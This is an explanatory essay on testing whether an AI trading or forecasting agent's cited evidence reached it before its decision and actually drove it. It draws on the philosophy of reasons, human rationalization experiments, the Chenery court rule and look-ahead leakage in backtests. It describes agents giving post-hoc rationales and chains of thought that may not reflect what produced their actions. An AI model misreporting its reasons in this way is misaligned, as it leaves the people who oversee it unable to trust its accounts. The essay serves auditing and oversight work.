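# Checking whether an agent's cited evidence preceded and drove its decisions

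## Two questions about a stated reason

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running searches, sending messages and placing orders. Agents usually give reasons for their actions, and other people often have to rely on those reasons. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm that deploys a trading agent must be able to account for what the agent knew and why it acted, and that the agent's own explanation is weak evidence of both. A reviewer can ask whether the cited evidence had reached the agent when it decided, and whether the decision would have been different without that evidence. The reviewer can use clocks and logs to answer the first question, but needs an experiment to answer the second.

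In an invented example, an agent buys a share in a manufacturer at 10:02. Its rationale, the reasons it states for the decision, cites an upgrade from a bank's analyst and a company filing that reports rising profits. The bank published the upgrade at 10:05, so it could not have influenced the trade. The agent opened the filing at 09:58, so the filing passes the timing check. But when a reviewer removes the filing, changes nothing else and reruns the decision, the agent still buys.

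Both reasons are now in doubt, though nothing here shows that the purchase was bad or that the agent was lying. Rising profits may be an excellent reason to buy a share. To identify exactly what went wrong, we need to distinguish four properties that a cited reason can have or lack.

### Availability, causal use, support and sincerity

Availability means that the cited evidence reached the decider before decision time, the moment after which further information can no longer change the action. For the trade, that moment is 10:02 at the latest. A filing that had been on a public website since Monday was not available to an agent that had never taken it in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a similar condition for people. A consideration can motivate someone only if she has "epistemic contact" with it, meaning that she knows or believes it.

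Causal use means that the evidence made a difference to the decision, which can be shown by changing the evidence and rerunning the agent. An agent can have a reason without acting on it. The encyclopedia's example is a person who has two reasons to hoover early in the morning, because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may believe she has both reasons but act on only one. Donald Davidson based an influential 1963 argument on this point. The commentary *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* quotes his observation that someone may have a good enough reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason.

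One philosophical account of what a belief rests on is close to the reviewer's rerun. As *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes it, a belief rests, roughly, on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose that reason. On a rival account, what a belief rests on depends on what the person would say to defend it if asked, which is the testimony in doubt here.

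Support means that the evidence, if true, backs the claim or action, whether or not the decider used it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she does so to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Derek Parfit describes the reverse case, in which someone jumps into a canal because of a belief that gave them no good reason to jump. The evidence must also be about the right object. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, and notes that reading an amount of $49.99 on one charge establishes nothing about the amount of another, even if the two match.

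A stated reason is sincere if whoever states it believes it to be the reason. In *Lying and Insincerity*, Marsili writes that "sincerity is measured against the mind, not against the world," and adds that it comes in degrees, since speakers are often only fairly confident of what they assert. Sincerity is hard to check in a language model because nobody can simply look up its beliefs, if it has any. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that researchers can sometimes determine what a system assesses as true, and treats honesty as "operationally undefined" where they cannot.

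*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) offers a practical substitute. It first checks that a model holds a belief consistently, then measures honesty by comparing the model's statement with that belief. It measures accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. This helps more with a statement such as "profits rose" than with "I bought because profits rose", since a model might have a consistent belief about the profits and none about why it bought. A reviewer can test availability and causal use without settling what the agent believes.

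Each of the four can hold while the other three fail, though some of these cases are a little contrived. The cases are easier to picture with a human trader.

| What holds | A case in which the other three fail |
|---|---|
| Availability | Before buying, a trader opened a notice of the company's new postal address. It backs nothing and changed nothing, and he cites it as cover. |
| Causal use | In an exercise set in 2019, a trader half-remembers a 2020 story about a different company with a similar name. The memory tips him into buying. He offers the story as an excuse, convinced that he really bought on the price chart. |
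| Support | The 10:05 upgrade would justify buying. A trader who bought at 10:02 cites it, fully aware that she had not seen it. |
| Sincerity | A trader honestly thinks that she bought on news of a takeover bid. The news came out after her purchase and concerned another company. |

In a live trade, evidence can influence a decision only if it reaches the decider first. Evidence that arrived after the decision therefore cannot have been the reason for it, while earlier arrival does little to show that the evidence was used. Later information can influence a decision only when the decision date is artificial, as in a simulation of the past. This fault is known as look-ahead leakage.

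Causal use is not always clear-cut either. Suppose the agent also had a news summary that repeated the filing's profit figures. Removing either document alone would change nothing, but removing both might stop the purchase. Strictly, then, the reviewer in the invented trade has shown only that the agent did not need the filing. Bondy notes an opposite difficulty for causal accounts of belief, which is that a reason can cause a belief that does not rest on it. For example, a very long filing might change a trade merely by crowding another document out of the agent's view, in which case the agent would not have bought on the basis of what the filing said.

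Agents also vary from run to run. Suppose an agent buys in 18 of 20 runs on identical inputs. If the reviewer removes the filing, reruns the agent once, and it doesn't buy, that shows little about whether the filing mattered. The reviewer has to measure the ordinary variation (the noise floor) before giving much weight to a difference.

Faithfulness is the match between a stated rationale and what produced the decision, though some researchers have used the word to mean support. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) separates the two for answers that cite documents. A citation is correct if the document backs the statement, and faithful if the answer causally depended on the document. Giving reasons that did not produce the decision is called post-hoc rationalization, whether or not there is intent to deceive. People do it too, often in good faith.

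### Inside the agent

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to process and generate language. It writes a small piece at a time and usually picks each piece with some randomness, which is one reason runs differ. An agent adds the ability to act. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an AI agent as a system that can use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the working cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs this cycle.

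At 09:58 the agent in the example opens the filing with a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness carries out. Many tool calls only gather information. Lin and colleagues reserve the term "consequential actions" for those that change something outside the agent, such as the order at 10:02. Opening the filing adds its text to the context, which is all the instructions, earlier messages, documents and tool results available to the model when it produces its next output. Retrieval means fetching outside material into the context while the model is running.

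Before it orders, the agent may also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. This text can improve performance and gives a reviewer something to read. But it is written by the same model whose decision is under review, so it needs testing like any other rationale.

A model's decision can depend on its parametric memory as well as its context. Parametric memory is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It mostly ends at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. If the training text was full of praise for the manufacturer, the agent might buy just as readily without the filing in its context as with it.

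*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) provides direct evidence of such a pull. Yang gave agents identical numerical data and changed only the scenario around the numbers, in medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting. Across twelve pairings of agent and domain, the agents more readily reached an affirmative conclusion when the framing matched something they already considered likely. Some also searched more extensively or chose a different analysis when the framing changed. The task did not specify these leanings, and a reader of the decision record would not see them.

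Researchers with access to the network itself can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from the activations, such as whether the model is likely to choose "buy". A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model's decision depends on it.

### Why trades, forecasts and tool calls suit the test

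Most stated reasons are hard to check. When someone explains why they chose their career, there is no agreed moment of decision, no record of what they had read by then, and no way to rerun the decision. Reasons given for trades, forecasts and tool calls are much easier to check. The action happens at a known time, and the harness can log what entered the context and when. A reviewer can often rerun the decision with something changed, and the outcome later becomes known.

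The time of an order shows only the latest point at which the agent could have decided, since it may have settled on buying well before 10:02. Older trading algorithms followed written logic, so an inspector could read why they placed an order. Ren and colleagues observe that an agent's order trail still shows what it ordered but no longer why, and they class its stated reasoning as "a claim to test, not a record". Testing that claim requires a decision record, which keeps together the inputs, times, model version, rationale, approvals and action for one decision. Rerunning that decision on the same inputs and configuration is called a replay.

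Forecasts are also useful because they are numbers, so they can show smaller shifts in judgment. A probability can fall from 0.70 to 0.62 as the case for it weakens, while a trade may stay a "buy" even after its case has weakened considerably. In its tests of a forecasting model, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) counts a change of more than 0.05 as a clear movement.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, after the US Weather Bureau's Glenn Brier. For events that either happen or do not, it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

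BS = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given in forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the agent bought a share and attached an 80% forecast that it would close higher. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the share closes higher and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Brier's original formula, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice these figures.

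Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs, and his score achieves this. A forecaster who believes the chance is p and states f expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero when f = p. Lower scores are better, so she expects to do best by reporting the probability she believes.

The score rewards an honest probability but doesn't measure the reasons behind it. If the share closes higher, the agent gets the same 0.04 whether it relied on the filing, on parametric memory or on almost nothing. The encyclopedia has two cases that illustrate this point. A man bets heavily on a horse on a hunch, and it wins. Someone else leaves for an appointment after glancing at a stopped clock that reads five, when it happens to be five. Some philosophers conclude that the facts guided neither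 of them and that both got lucky.

Lin and colleagues describe the equivalent for tools, in which an agent can refund the correct charge for the correct amount, and receive confirmation, without having checked that the charge was a duplicate. A bad outcome doesn't show that the stated reason was false, either. An agent may buy a share because of a filing, as it stated, and the share may still fall.

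## How people explain decisions after making them

Psychologists began testing people's stated reasons long before there were AI agents. They usually change something that might affect a decision, see whether the decision changes, and compare the result with the reasons people give. In many of these experiments, people gave fluent explanations that were wrong. Psychologists still disagree about how far the results generalize, and some of the famous experiments provide weaker evidence than their reputation suggests.

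### Rationalization and its neighbours

Suppose an investor buys a share on a tip from her brother-in-law. When a friend asks why, she looks over the company's accounts and answers that it has very little debt. This is post-hoc rationalization, because the low debt was not why she bought the share. If she remembers the tip and hides it out of embarrassment, she is also lying. If she has come to believe that the debt persuaded her, she is sincere but mistaken.

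Confabulation is a clinical term for a false account that someone gives without meaning to deceive, often to fill a gap in memory. A patient with severe amnesia who has spent weeks in hospital might say that he was at the office this morning. Such an account need not be about reasons, but some psychologists also use the word for sincere but invented reasons, and in that sense it overlaps with rationalization.

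Two other errors affect what people remember about a decision. An investor shows hindsight bias if she thought a share had a 60% chance of rising and, after it rises, remembers having been 80% sure. Choice-supportive memory makes people remember the option they chose as better than it was. Someone who picked one flat over another may later remember it as having the bigger kitchen, when the other flat had it. In both cases the person's original reasons may have been genuine.

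Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which people misremembered their earlier opinions. George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' views on 30 social issues, including busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put the students into discussion groups of three who agreed about busing, plus a fourth student who secretly worked for the experimenters and argued the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. When asked to recall their original view, and warned that the experimenters would check, on average they remembered having opposed busing all along. A control group recalled its views accurately. The experimenters could detect the change only because they had kept the first questionnaire.

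### Causes that people fail to report

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. On their account, people explain a choice mostly by judging what could plausibly have caused it, so the explanation is right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

The best-known evidence in "Telling More Than We Can Know" comes from a shop, where interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

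Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, repeat an objection that Smith and Miller first made in 1978. Shoppers tend to look at items one at a time, usually from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair of stockings with the one before and switches to the new pair unless it seems worse, she will choose the rightmost of several identical pairs even though she is judging quality. Newell and Shanks compare the original conclusion, that position unconsciously influenced the choice, to saying that someone who viewed four apartments on successive days and chose the one she saw on Thursday was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

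The objection is a good one, but it supports the shopper's account of how she chose more than her account of why she ended up with that pair. The pairs did not differ in quality, so quality cannot have led her to one over another. Position did affect her choice, through the order in which she looked at the pairs. A full explanation would include both her rule and that order, and she could report only the rule.

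In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did a word association task. Learning the pair "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

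Some of those answers may have been true. If 10% of students give the target word without a cue and 20% give it with one, about half of the cued students who said "Tide" would probably have said it anyway. The experiment shows that the cue influenced the group, but not which students it influenced. Asking the students directly didn't settle this. About a third said the words had probably affected them, but for some target words nobody reported an effect, and for one, 2.44 times as many students reported an effect as the cue had probably influenced.

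People also cite influences that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an upsetting passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. For some readers they cut a description of the baby's messy crib, much as an ablation removes one of an agent's inputs. The cut made no detectable difference to how moved readers said they were, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the story's impact.

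Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. They also acknowledged that some participants may have denied a real influence to avoid looking silly, and that others may have reported a false one because the experimenter seemed to expect it. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues this last point much more strongly. It concludes that the evidence does not hold up when one analyses how the experiments signalled the expected answers, and that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective.

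Their most useful idea for reviewing stated reasons is to compare them with an outsider's guesses. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows varied five details in a long file on a job applicant, including whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Women who read the file rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect a person's ratings.

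| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that credentials should count, and had almost no accuracy on the rest. The outsiders did about as well throughout. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. An agent's report that it bought a share because profits rose would rarely pass this test, since almost anyone could guess that reason.

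These correlations are rough because they compare averages over only five details, and they reveal little about any individual reader. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own thinking. Newell and Shanks report that later experiments also found that people predict the causes of their own behaviour better than observers do. The strongest form of Nisbett and Wilson's claim, that people know no more than onlookers about why they acted, now looks overstated. Their evidence that people can miss a real cause or report a false one is harder to dismiss.

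### Explaining a choice when someone else knows the cause

In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to hang a weight on one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds. One psychology professor said he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

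Just under a third of Maier's participants credited the hint after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before showing them the real one, which was a moving cord. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. The participants who correctly credited the real hint may therefore also have picked whatever looked like a plausible cause.

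Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, P.S., a chicken claw that only his left hemisphere could see and a snowy scene that only his right hemisphere could see. They then asked him to choose related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, pointed to a shovel. His speech came from the left hemisphere, which had not seen the snow. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

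The shovel did suit a chicken shed, so the explanation sounded sensible. The experimenters could tell it was wrong only because they knew what each hemisphere had seen. Such patients are rare and their brains are unusual, so the case is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans found people without brain damage doing something similar with a logic puzzle. In Wason's selection task, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards might show B, L, 3 and 7. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is B and 7, because a B with a 7 behind it would break the rule, but most people choose B and 3. If the rule instead says that there is *not* a 3 behind a B, B and 3 is correct, and most people choose it.

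With the second rule, people tended to justify their choice correctly, saying that they were looking for a card that would prove the rule false. With the first rule, the same people made the same choice but said that they were trying to prove the rule true. If they had answered correctly because they understood falsification, that understanding should have helped them with the first rule too. Wason and Evans suggested that people were simply choosing the cards that the rule mentioned and finding reasons afterwards. In a follow-up, they told different groups that different solutions were correct and asked them to explain why. People justified whichever solution they were given, usually with high confidence. The follow-up is weaker evidence, because people who justify an answer on request are not claiming that they reached it themselves.

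Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

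Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including every switch they claimed to have spotted when questioned later, the total was no more than 26%. They noticed no more switches when the two faces were less alike, but they noticed more when they could take as long as they liked to choose. Of the participants who noticed none of the switches, 84% believed that they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them.

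Some of the explanations cannot have been true. A participant might say that he chose a woman for her dark hair when the woman he had pointed to was blonde. Other explanations clearly described the original choice, as when a participant praised a smile but the face now in their hand was solemn. The researchers call the failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

Independent raters compared explanations of switched and unswitched choices and found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were. But the explanations averaged only 33 characters for unswitched choices and 38 for switched ones, which leaves little room for differences to show. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, their result casts suspicion even on explanations of unswitched choices. The experiment does not establish that, because a person can have a good reason for choosing one face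 and still invent a reason when handed the other.

The effect has held up well in repeats, at least those by the same group. In the group's computer versions, people detected 19% of switches between abstract patterns, 32% between women's faces and 37% between men's faces. In the version with men's faces, eye-tracking confirmed that participants had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. The group later switched samples of jam and tea on shoppers who had just tasted or smelled them, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches.

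McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, tried the method on pensions. They asked 100 people in Ireland, two of whom withdrew, to build portfolios of three to six funds from realistic brochures. They then showed each participant the portfolio on a screen and asked them to explain every fund in it. In the second of five rounds they replaced one fund with a similar one, and in the fourth with one of very different risk. Participants detected between 28.5% and 37.2% of all the switches. The figure is a range because the experiment stopped when someone noticed a switch, so nobody knows whether those who noticed the first would have noticed the second.

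Of the 115 explanations that followed undetected switches, only 20% contained a detail that fitted the new fund and contradicted the old one. For example, one participant praised the boom in Asia after originally choosing a fund of American and European bonds. In 62%, participants described the fund they had originally chosen. One said they had picked a biotechnology fund for its European government bonds, which were actually in their original choice.

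That participant probably gave a true reason for the original choice but attached it to the wrong fund. Most of the pension participants seem to have remembered roughly what they wanted but failed to read the screen closely. The longer they had spent on a portfolio, the more likely they were to notice a switch. The money was also hypothetical, and McLaughlin and Somerville say the field badly needs experiments where choices have real consequences.

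### Comparing stated reasons with many decisions

Most decisions do not come with an experimenter who knows their cause. Policy capturing gets round this by collecting many decisions from the same person and working out which pieces of information, or cues, those decisions followed. A researcher might show a stockbroker a series of companies, each described by its debt, earnings and growth, and ask her to rate them. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce her ratings:

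J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

Here J is the rating, each x is the value of one cue, each b is the weight on that cue, and e is the part of the rating the formula doesn't explain. If the weight on debt is close to zero, her ratings hardly changed with debt when the other cues stayed the same. The researcher also asks her how much each cue mattered, often by having her divide 100 points among them. If she gives debt 40 points even though its weight is close to zero, her account of her method doesn't match her ratings.

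Such mismatches are common. In a 1971 research review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that every study that allowed the comparison had "found serious discrepancies" between stated and measured weights. *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, by Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, examined how 13 professional stockbrokers chose stocks. Newell and Shanks report that the correlation between the brokers' stated and measured weights was only 0.34. Across this research, people tended to overstate their reliance on minor cues and understate their reliance on major ones.

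Nisbett and Wilson were surprised that the stated weights matched the measured ones at all. They suspected that the usual participants, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, were reciting what their training had taught them about weighing evidence. They proposed asking a broker what weights a colleague would use, and crediting her with self-knowledge only if her account of her own weights predicted her decisions better than this outsider's guess did.

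Newell and Shanks raise the opposite worry, that people know more about their own judgments than these studies allow them to report. Researchers calculate the measured weights from dozens or hundreds of decisions but usually get the stated weights from a single answer at the end. The question is also ambiguous. A broker asked "how important is debt?" may say how well debt predicts a company's success, when the researcher wants to know how much it influenced the broker's decisions.

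People have a better chance of showing insight into their decisions on a recognition test. Clare Harries and colleagues asked 32 family doctors to decide whether to prescribe drugs, such as cholesterol-lowering ones, to 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues. Ten months later, they showed each doctor 12 bar charts of the measured weights given to the cues, one of them the doctor's own, and asked for the three closest to their own practice. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% by chance, so they had some insight into their decisions.

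The formula may also be wrong. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks described by 11 factors. Both did a substantial amount of what he calls configural processing, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For instance, a broker might worry about high debt only when earnings are falling. A formula that gives debt a fixed weight would misdescribe how she judges stocks, and her own account could be more accurate.

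Correlated cues also make it hard to compare people's explanations with their decisions. Being overweight and having high blood pressure are correlated in real patients, so a doctor may use either as a sign of the same risk. Researchers often construct hypothetical patients in whom the two are unrelated, because a regression cannot otherwise separate their effects. If the doctor still switches between the two, the regression will show moderate reliance on each, even though the doctor reasonably calls both very important. The same problem arises in tests of agents when two documents repeat the same fact.

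Mandeep Dhami applied policy capturing to real decisions by observing bail hearings in two London courts. Magistrates are supposed to weigh factors such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record and community ties. Dhami found that a much simpler rule predicted their decisions better than a model that weighed all the information. The rule depended largely on what others had already done or asked for, such as whether the prosecution opposed bail or an earlier court had imposed conditions, so the magistrates often seemed to be following someone else's judgment.

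Dhami could not vary the cases, however, and prosecutors presumably oppose bail more often when the offence is serious. A magistrate who weighed the seriousness herself might therefore appear to be following the prosecutor. To tell which she was doing, a researcher would have to change only the prosecutor's request, which is possible with hypothetical cases but not in a working court.

Policy capturing is the closest human counterpart to testing an agent's inputs. Its main limitation is that people remember their earlier answers. If a researcher shows a broker the same company twice, changing only the debt, her first answer may affect her second. The researcher therefore has to pool many different cases and infer how she would have responded to that change. An agent can face the same decision again with no memory of the first run, so a reviewer can test a single decision directly.

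### Reports made during the task

Nisbett and Wilson limited their conclusion to questions asked seconds or minutes after a response. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the early 1980s that the timing and wording of the question matter a great deal. They held that people can report what they are currently attending to, so researchers should ask them to think aloud as they work, without explaining themselves. Asking someone "why did you do that?" makes them work out an answer, which may include things that never crossed their mind during the task.

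Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud might say "six fours are 24, carry the two". This is good evidence of her steps and their order, but not of how she retrieved the fact that six fours are 24. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. He had reported a step, but the process that produced it was still hidden.

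Experiments partly support the emphasis on timing. One comparison of methods found substantial forgetting or fabrication on every task when people reported their thoughts afterwards. But it also concluded that researchers should test the validity of any such report instead of trusting theory. David Lagnado and colleagues had people learn to make predictions from several cues and, on every trial, rate how much they had relied on each cue. The ratings correlated strongly with the weights the researchers derived from the predictions. People predicted just as accurately without giving ratings, so reporting probably had not changed their method.

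Thinking aloud still leaves out whatever the person isn't attending to. A shopper comparing stockings would talk about the knit and the sheerness but have no reason to mention that she had started on the left. A language model's chain of thought resembles thinking aloud but has a further weakness, because the model's answer may be fixed before the chain of thought begins.

A false explanation can still be useful. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in 2020 that much behaviour comes from habit, instinct and social norms, which may contain good information that people have never put into words. When people invent beliefs and desires that would have made their action sensible, and then adopt them, they make some of that information available for later reasoning. For example, a woman who avoids a street purely out of habit might conclude that it is dangerous, and use that belief to plan a different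 journey.

Critics replied that people often rationalize to protect their self-image or to persuade others. A reason invented for those purposes may carry little information about why the action was a good idea, if it was one. Even if Cushman is right, his argument is only about how useful the invented reason is for future decisions. The woman may be right that the street is dangerous, but she avoided it out of habit.

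### The reasons an agency gave when it acted

When American courts review a government agency's decision, their basic rule is not to uphold it for reasons supplied after the fact. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). A company's managers had bought preferred shares during its reorganization, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other holders. The Commission relied on what it took to be established legal principles about the duties of managers, but the Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers defended the decision on other grounds, but the Court would not uphold it on those grounds because the Commission had not relied on them when it acted.

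The Court sent the case back without saying that the outcome was wrong. The Commission reached the same result, this time giving reasons based on its own experience of reorganizations, and in 1947 the Court upheld the new decision. An agency may therefore replace a bad reason with a better one, but it has to make a new decision because its lawyers can't supply the better reason in court.

The Chenery rule prevents one kind of post-hoc rationalization, in which someone adds the reason after the decision. Following the rule doesn't show that the reason an agency gave at the time produced the decision. Courts are normally reluctant to investigate whether it did, and an official having unstated reasons as well doesn't necessarily make the decision unlawful.

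In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court looked beyond the stated reason for a decision. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided that the 2020 census should ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department had requested the question to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Justice Department's letter arrived in December 2017, months after they started looking.

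The Court held, five to four, that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support adding the question. A different five-to-four majority held that the voting-rights explanation "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the department. Chief Justice John Roberts was in both majorities. The stated reason had been in the official record from the start and might have justified the question, but the second majority rejected it because of emails and testimony that the department's original record had left out.

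## Establishing what an agent could have known at the time

Dates were part of the evidence in the census case, and they are just as useful for checking an agent. But a piece of evidence usually has several dates, and only one shows when the agent received it.

### Four times for one document

The company filing in the invented trade describes profits from a quarter that ended in March. The company published it on a Monday in May, a data provider added it to a database on Tuesday, and the agent opened it at 09:58 on Wednesday. Only the Wednesday time establishes when the agent had the filing, though the publication time can still rule out the filing as a reason for any earlier decision. If an agent uses tools, the log of when each item entered its context also shows whether it checked something before or after it acted.

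Statistics offices revise their figures, which makes economic data harder to date. Suppose an office announces on 30 January that the economy grew by 2.0% in the last quarter of the year, then lowers the figure to 0.4% on 27 February. A researcher later simulates a decision made on 10 February but gives the agent the revised figure. The agent sells its shares, citing growth of only 0.4%. A reviewer who checks only that the quarter had ended and that the office had published a figure for it by 10 February will find nothing wrong. But nobody outside the office could have known the 0.4% figure until 27 February.

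A database can prevent this mistake by keeping two time axes. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, describes the standard distinction between valid time, the period for which a fact holds, and transaction time, the moment at which the database stored it. When the office revises its figure, the database keeps the old row and adds a new one:

| Valid time | Growth | Recorded from | Recorded until |
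|---|---|---|---|
| October–December | 2.0% | 30 January | 27 February |
| October–December | 0.4% | 27 February | Still current |

A researcher can then query the database for the October–December figure as it stood on 10 February, and get 2.0%. The time a fact applies to and the time it is recorded are independent, so a system may record a central bank's new interest rate before it takes effect, or correct a figure long after the period it describes.

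Transaction time shows when the database recorded a row. That may be later than the publication date, and it doesn't show that the agent ever saw the row. A decision record therefore also needs the time the figure entered the agent's context. Anyone who can edit the database could also backdate a row undetected, unless the timestamps are tamper-evident.

### Wrong dates and changing web pages

Small errors in publication time can make a useless trading rule look profitable. Many simulations match news to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 is paired with that day's 16:00 closing price. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect using a simple rule without a language model. The rule bought a share after a headline reporting good results or a better outlook, and bet against it after bad news.

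The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade when Wang matched headlines by calendar date and traded at closing prices. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening price. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points under the first method and lost 8.3 under the second.

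Wang also tested a check for such leaks in an agent's simulation. The check replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then replays the agent's recorded replies. If anything the agent sees up to that day changes, later information must have leaked in. Wang planted 48 leaks and first ran the check on days at fixed points in each period. It missed 12, all in 2026 runs where the agent made no decision on any of the chosen days. When Wang ran the check on decision days instead, it caught all 48.

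Web pages are harder to date because their owners often change them. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter for pages from before a given date on 393 forecasting questions with known answers. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the date, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. Causes of these leaks included updated pages, boxes of related content and unreliable date labels. Forecasts based on leak-free pages had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%. With pages that leaked heavily, the score improved to 0.10.

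*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. It also describes a subtler leak through search rankings. A search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, ranked articles about conflict in the Middle East highly. Those articles could all be old, but their ranking was probably due to the 2023 attack on Israel. A reviewer who checked only the articles' dates would miss this.

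### A gateway for simulated dates

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, avoid live search by giving agents a fixed collection of 14,141 articles. Their benchmark, WorldReasoner, has 345 forecasting questions whose answers are now known, 97 from the prediction market Polymarket and 248 based on news stories. Each task has a simulated forecast date, normally halfway between the question's start and its resolution. The agent's searches go through a gateway that returns only items dated before the simulated date:

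visible items = {a : τ(a) < t}

Here τ(a) is the timestamp of item a, and t is the simulated date. Because the collection doesn't change, anyone can later rerun a task with the same evidence available to the agent.

The main experiment used 120 of the questions and six models. Chi and colleagues excluded a model from any question that opened before the model's knowledge cutoff, which left 525 model-question pairs. The models answered 58.7% correctly without search and 68.8% with it. Both figures cover the same pairs, so search probably improved the forecasts, though this doesn't show which articles mattered. When the gateway allowed evidence up to a day before resolution, accuracy rose to 74.7%.

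WorldReasoner also gives each forecast a source precision score:

source precision = |C ∩ H| / |C|

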